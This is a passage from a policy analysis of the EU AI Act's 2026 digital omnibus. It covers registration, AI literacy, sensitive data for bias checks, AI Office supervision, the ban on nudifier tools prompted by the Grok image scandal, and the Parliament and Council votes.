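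The omnibus also clarifies when manufacturers of high-risk products can skip an outside assessment. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, and including AI in the product does not remove that option. But the manufacturer must then also follow standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The standards are late, which leaves manufacturers uncertain, and until either the standards or the specifications are available, they must pay for an outside assessment.

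### The Commission's objection to its deadlines

The compromise gave the Commission until 1 August 2027 to issue guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law, and until 2 August 2027 to adopt the delegated acts that limit duplicate requirements. The Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about both deadlines in a statement for the Council's minutes, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

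The Commission argued that the deadline for the delegated acts could turn the mechanism into a "one-time exercise", even though new overlaps would keep appearing as the EU updated its product laws. This worry seems overstated, because the regulation lets the Commission adopt such acts for five years from July 2026 and extends that period automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. That suggests the Commission can adopt more of them after August 2027.

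It also complained that a deadline a full year before the Annex I rules start could make the guidelines less reliable. But product makers can fairly expect a year's notice of the guidelines, as Virkkunen had wanted for standards. The early deadline for the delegated acts also helps them, because Parliament and the Council could delay an act the Commission adopts on the last permitted day until February 2028, six months before manufacturers have to comply.

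The Commission has since started work on the AI requirements for machinery, according to Social Europe. Parliament or the Council can delay these by up to four months, so the Commission needs to adopt them by the beginning of April 2028, and manufacturers will want to see them well before that. Makers of medical devices or toys will face the full AI Act if the Commission misses its 2027 deadline for those products, but if it misses the 2028 deadline for machinery, robots with high-risk AI will go on sale without the requirements that were supposed to replace the Act's.

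## Safeguards restored, a new ban and the final votes

While the dispute over products held up the deal, Parliament and the Council were already close on most of the safeguards that the Commission had wanted to loosen. In their mandates, both kept the registration duty and tightened the conditions for using sensitive data. Both also added a ban on nudifiers, AI tools that make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, which the Commission had not proposed. The European Union's comparison of the negotiating texts shows that, on these safeguards, they differed mainly over AI literacy.

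| Issue | Commission's proposal | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Abolish it | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it, with less information |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Any AI system, where "necessary" | Any AI system, but "strictly necessary" only for providers of high-risk systems | Any AI system, where "strictly necessary" | As in the Council's mandate |
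| AI literacy | Governments and the Commission encourage companies | Companies must support it | Governments and the Commission encourage companies | Companies must support it |
| Marking by generative AI already on the market | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | Extra time, despite Greece's objection | By 2 December 2026 |
| Nudifiers | No ban | Ban, except for systems with "effective" safeguards | The same, plus child sexual abuse material | Ban on both, except for general tools with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards |

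### How the governments moved away from the Commission's text

Cyprus circulated a first compromise among the governments in late January 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* predicted a confrontation before officials discussed the draft on 30 January. The draft restored the original Act's wording that providers of high-risk systems could use sensitive data only where "strictly necessary".

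Many governments wanted tighter limits. Their comments, collected in a working document of 11 February, ran to 226 pages, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Poland asked for clearer privacy safeguards and Latvia for better security. Portugal wanted companies to consult the national data protection authority each time they relied on the exception. Austria found "strict necessity" too vague. Only Sweden supported the Commission's article without reservation.

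Most governments wanted to keep the registration duty but simplify it, and only France explicitly supported abolishing it. Governments were more evenly divided on AI literacy. Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted to move at least part of the task to governments and the Commission, while Malta, Belgium, Spain and France wanted companies to remain mainly responsible. The Council's mandate of 13 March was closer to the first group's position and stayed near the Commission's text on literacy.

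### Registration and literacy

Registration matters because providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the Annex III exception. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications and concludes that the software does only a narrow task. Without a registration requirement, a rejected applicant or a trade union could not easily find out that the company had exempted its own product. The European Parliament and Council called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the preamble to the final law.

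They did shorten the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system not to be high-risk, or list the member states where they sell it. They must still name the condition they rely on and keep a full assessment that national authorities can ask to see. The union could learn that the company claims the narrow-task exception, but would need an authority's help to find out whether the claim is justified. Outsiders lose some information, though much less than they would have under the Commission's proposal.

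The AI literacy requirement also returned in a reduced form. Under Parliament's wording, which largely prevailed, companies must take measures to "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

An employer can probably meet the new duty by offering a suitable course, even if some staff learn little from it. But it remains a duty, so companies will presumably save less than the Commission predicted. Parliament and the Council did not publish a new estimate of the savings.

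### Sensitive data for correcting bias

A company cannot easily check whether its software rejects more applicants of one ethnic origin if it does not know the applicants' origins. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data for these checks when "strictly necessary". The Commission wanted to extend this exception beyond those providers and to change "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

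The co-legislators accepted the extension but restored the stricter test. In its press release on the March vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament described its position as allowing the data "only when strictly necessary". This slightly overstated how strict its mandate was, because the mandate used "strictly" for providers of high-risk systems but only "necessary" for everyone else. The Council had used the stricter wording for both groups, and the negotiators adopted it.

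The word may matter less than the argument over it suggests, because even the Commission's version let a company use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company also had to restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it had corrected the bias. All these conditions are in the final law. A more substantial limit is that companies other than providers of high-risk systems may look only for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. A shop could hardly rely on this provision to find out its customers' religion in order to improve its product recommendations.

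The final article includes neither Portugal's consultation duty nor a definition of strict necessity. When the Council adopted the law in June, Belgium regretted that the concept had not been clarified further. Austria had made a similar complaint in February. Companies will have to decide how hard they must try with synthetic data before they may use real data.

### The AI Office and national sandboxes

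The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most of the systems the Commission had proposed to put under its supervision. The final law also covers cases where one company in a group makes the general-purpose model and another makes the system built on it, so a group cannot avoid that supervision by dividing the work between subsidiaries.

If OpenAI runs a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises it, but a national authority supervises a customer service assistant that an unrelated company builds on the same model. National authorities also continue to supervise AI in products covered by Annex I and in critical infrastructure, as well as certain systems used by police forces, border agencies, courts and financial institutions.

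The AI Office can inspect company premises, demand access to AI systems and impose fines. It can also accept a company's promises to comply and make them binding. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to step in, and the office must say within four months whether it will act. The co-legislators required "adequate resources" for the office but left the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

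The original Act let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request documents on high-risk systems directly. Under the omnibus, they must go through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, which has to obtain the documents from the company if necessary. Equality authorities keep any direct powers they have under other laws, but for those with few such powers, the extra step could slow an investigation into a biased hiring tool.

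Governments also gained a year to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each member state must have at least one, and the deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company developing hiring software will have only four months to use it before the Annex III rules start. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

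### The ban on nudifiers

The ban goes back to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the turn of 2026, a few weeks after the Commission published its proposal, users of the social network X used Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. The co-legislators did not name Grok in the law, but they cited the spread of "nudification" apps and described such images as sexual violence, particularly against women.

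The Council included a ban in its mandate of 13 March, and Parliament's committees followed five days later. McNamara welcomed the ban as part of the compromise among the political groups and called it "something that our citizens expect of the co-legislators", according to the European Parliament. Parliament's version covered realistic images and videos, while the Council's also covered audio and child sexual abuse material. The negotiators kept both additions.

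The final ban prohibits providers from selling AI systems intended to make such material. A provider of a general image generator also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These could include removing certain images from the training data, refusing certain requests and filtering the results. A company or public body that uses AI breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the forbidden material.

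Both mandates had required "effective" safeguards. The new wording is more lenient, and there is a reasonable case for it, because someone will eventually bypass almost any filter and a single success should not make a whole image generator illegal. But the new wording also gives providers more room to argue that they did enough. To limit this, the co-legislators wrote in the preamble that they expect safeguards to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report.

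Consent is harder to handle because the person shown must have agreed explicitly to that particular image. A provider whose tool is intended for intimate images therefore needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent. Asking the user to tick a box saying the person agreed would prove little, since the user may be lying. A stronger check might compare the photograph with an identity document, but the provider would then hold identity data alongside intimate images, which creates its own privacy risk. Most providers will probably find it easier to block such images altogether.

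The ban also has gaps. It does not apply to a realistic picture that leaves the intimate parts covered and shows no sexually explicit activity, and many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis. The ban on use also excludes private individuals, because the AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", leaves out personal, non-professional activity. If a pupil makes a nude image of a classmate at home, the authorities will have to rely on criminal or other national law, though the AI Act can still make it harder for the pupil to find such a tool.

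Since 2 December 2026, providers who break the ban have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office would enforce the ban for Grok on X, because X is a very large online platform. It is too early to tell how strictly the AI Office will judge a provider's safeguards.

### Reactions to the deal and the votes in Parliament

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, called for the rejection of the 7 May deal, while industry complained that it did too little. The negotiators argued that it would make compliance easier while keeping what the European Parliament called the Act's "main provisions and risk-based approach".

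That defence is largely fair for the safeguards, since registration, the literacy duty and the strict test for sensitive data all survived in some form. It is less convincing for the delay, because some systems may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission's own figures give industry's complaint some support, since much of the expected saving depended on ending the literacy duty. But companies got the full delay the Commission had offered.

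Parliament voted on the omnibus four times, twice on its mandate and twice on the deal. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reported the committees' second vote.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees on the mandate, 18 March | 101 | 9 | 8 | 86% |
| Full Parliament on the mandate, 26 March | 569 | 45 | 23 | 89% |
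| Committees on the deal, 2 June | 93 | 4 | 15 | 83% |
| Full Parliament on the deal, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 | 65% |

Between March and June, votes in favour in the full Parliament fell by 146, while abstentions rose by 151 and votes against by only 12. The European Parliament's roll-call data for 16 June show where the abstentions came from.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
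| European People's Party | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Social Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three groups to the right of the EPP accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. The mandate received 569 votes in March, more than the rest of Parliament has seats, so some of their members must have supported it then. The roll call does not record reasons for the change. In April, van Sparrentak had blamed the EPP and the far right for the failed trilogue, but the final majority came mostly from the EPP, the Social Democrats, Renew and the Greens, which supplied 373 of the 423 votes in favour. The Left was the only group in which most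 members voted against.

French members cast almost a third of all abstentions. Of the 73 who voted, 57 abstained, nine voted against and only seven voted in favour. The abstainers included Grégory Allione of Renew, so they were not all from the right. By comparison, 66 of the 90 German members who voted supported the deal.

### The Council's adoption and the marking obligation

The Council adopted the law on 29 June, at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record no votes against or abstentions. They do list dissenting governments for other laws adopted that day, so the vote on the omnibus was apparently unanimous.

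Belgium and Greece supported the law but added statements. Belgium made its agreement "contingent" on the nudifier ban. Both objected to the extra time for marking AI-generated content. Greece, which had already asked for the deadline not to be extended when the Council was preparing its mandate, expressed "strong dissatisfaction" because it considered the obligation important for trust in information and the democratic process. Belgium accepted that providers faced technical difficulties but thought that protection against deepfakes could not be delayed "without considerable risk".

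The extension covered only generative AI launched before 2 August 2026, and later systems had to mark their output from the start. It did not change the other transparency duties, including the duty of companies and public bodies to disclose the deepfakes they publish, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Greece and Belgium still had a point, because the older systems included the most widely used ones, and people who spread deepfakes to deceive are unlikely to label them. Machine-readable marks could help platforms detect such images without relying on the person who posts them. But Parliament and the Council had cut the six extra months proposed by the Commission to four, and the extension ended on 2 December 2026.
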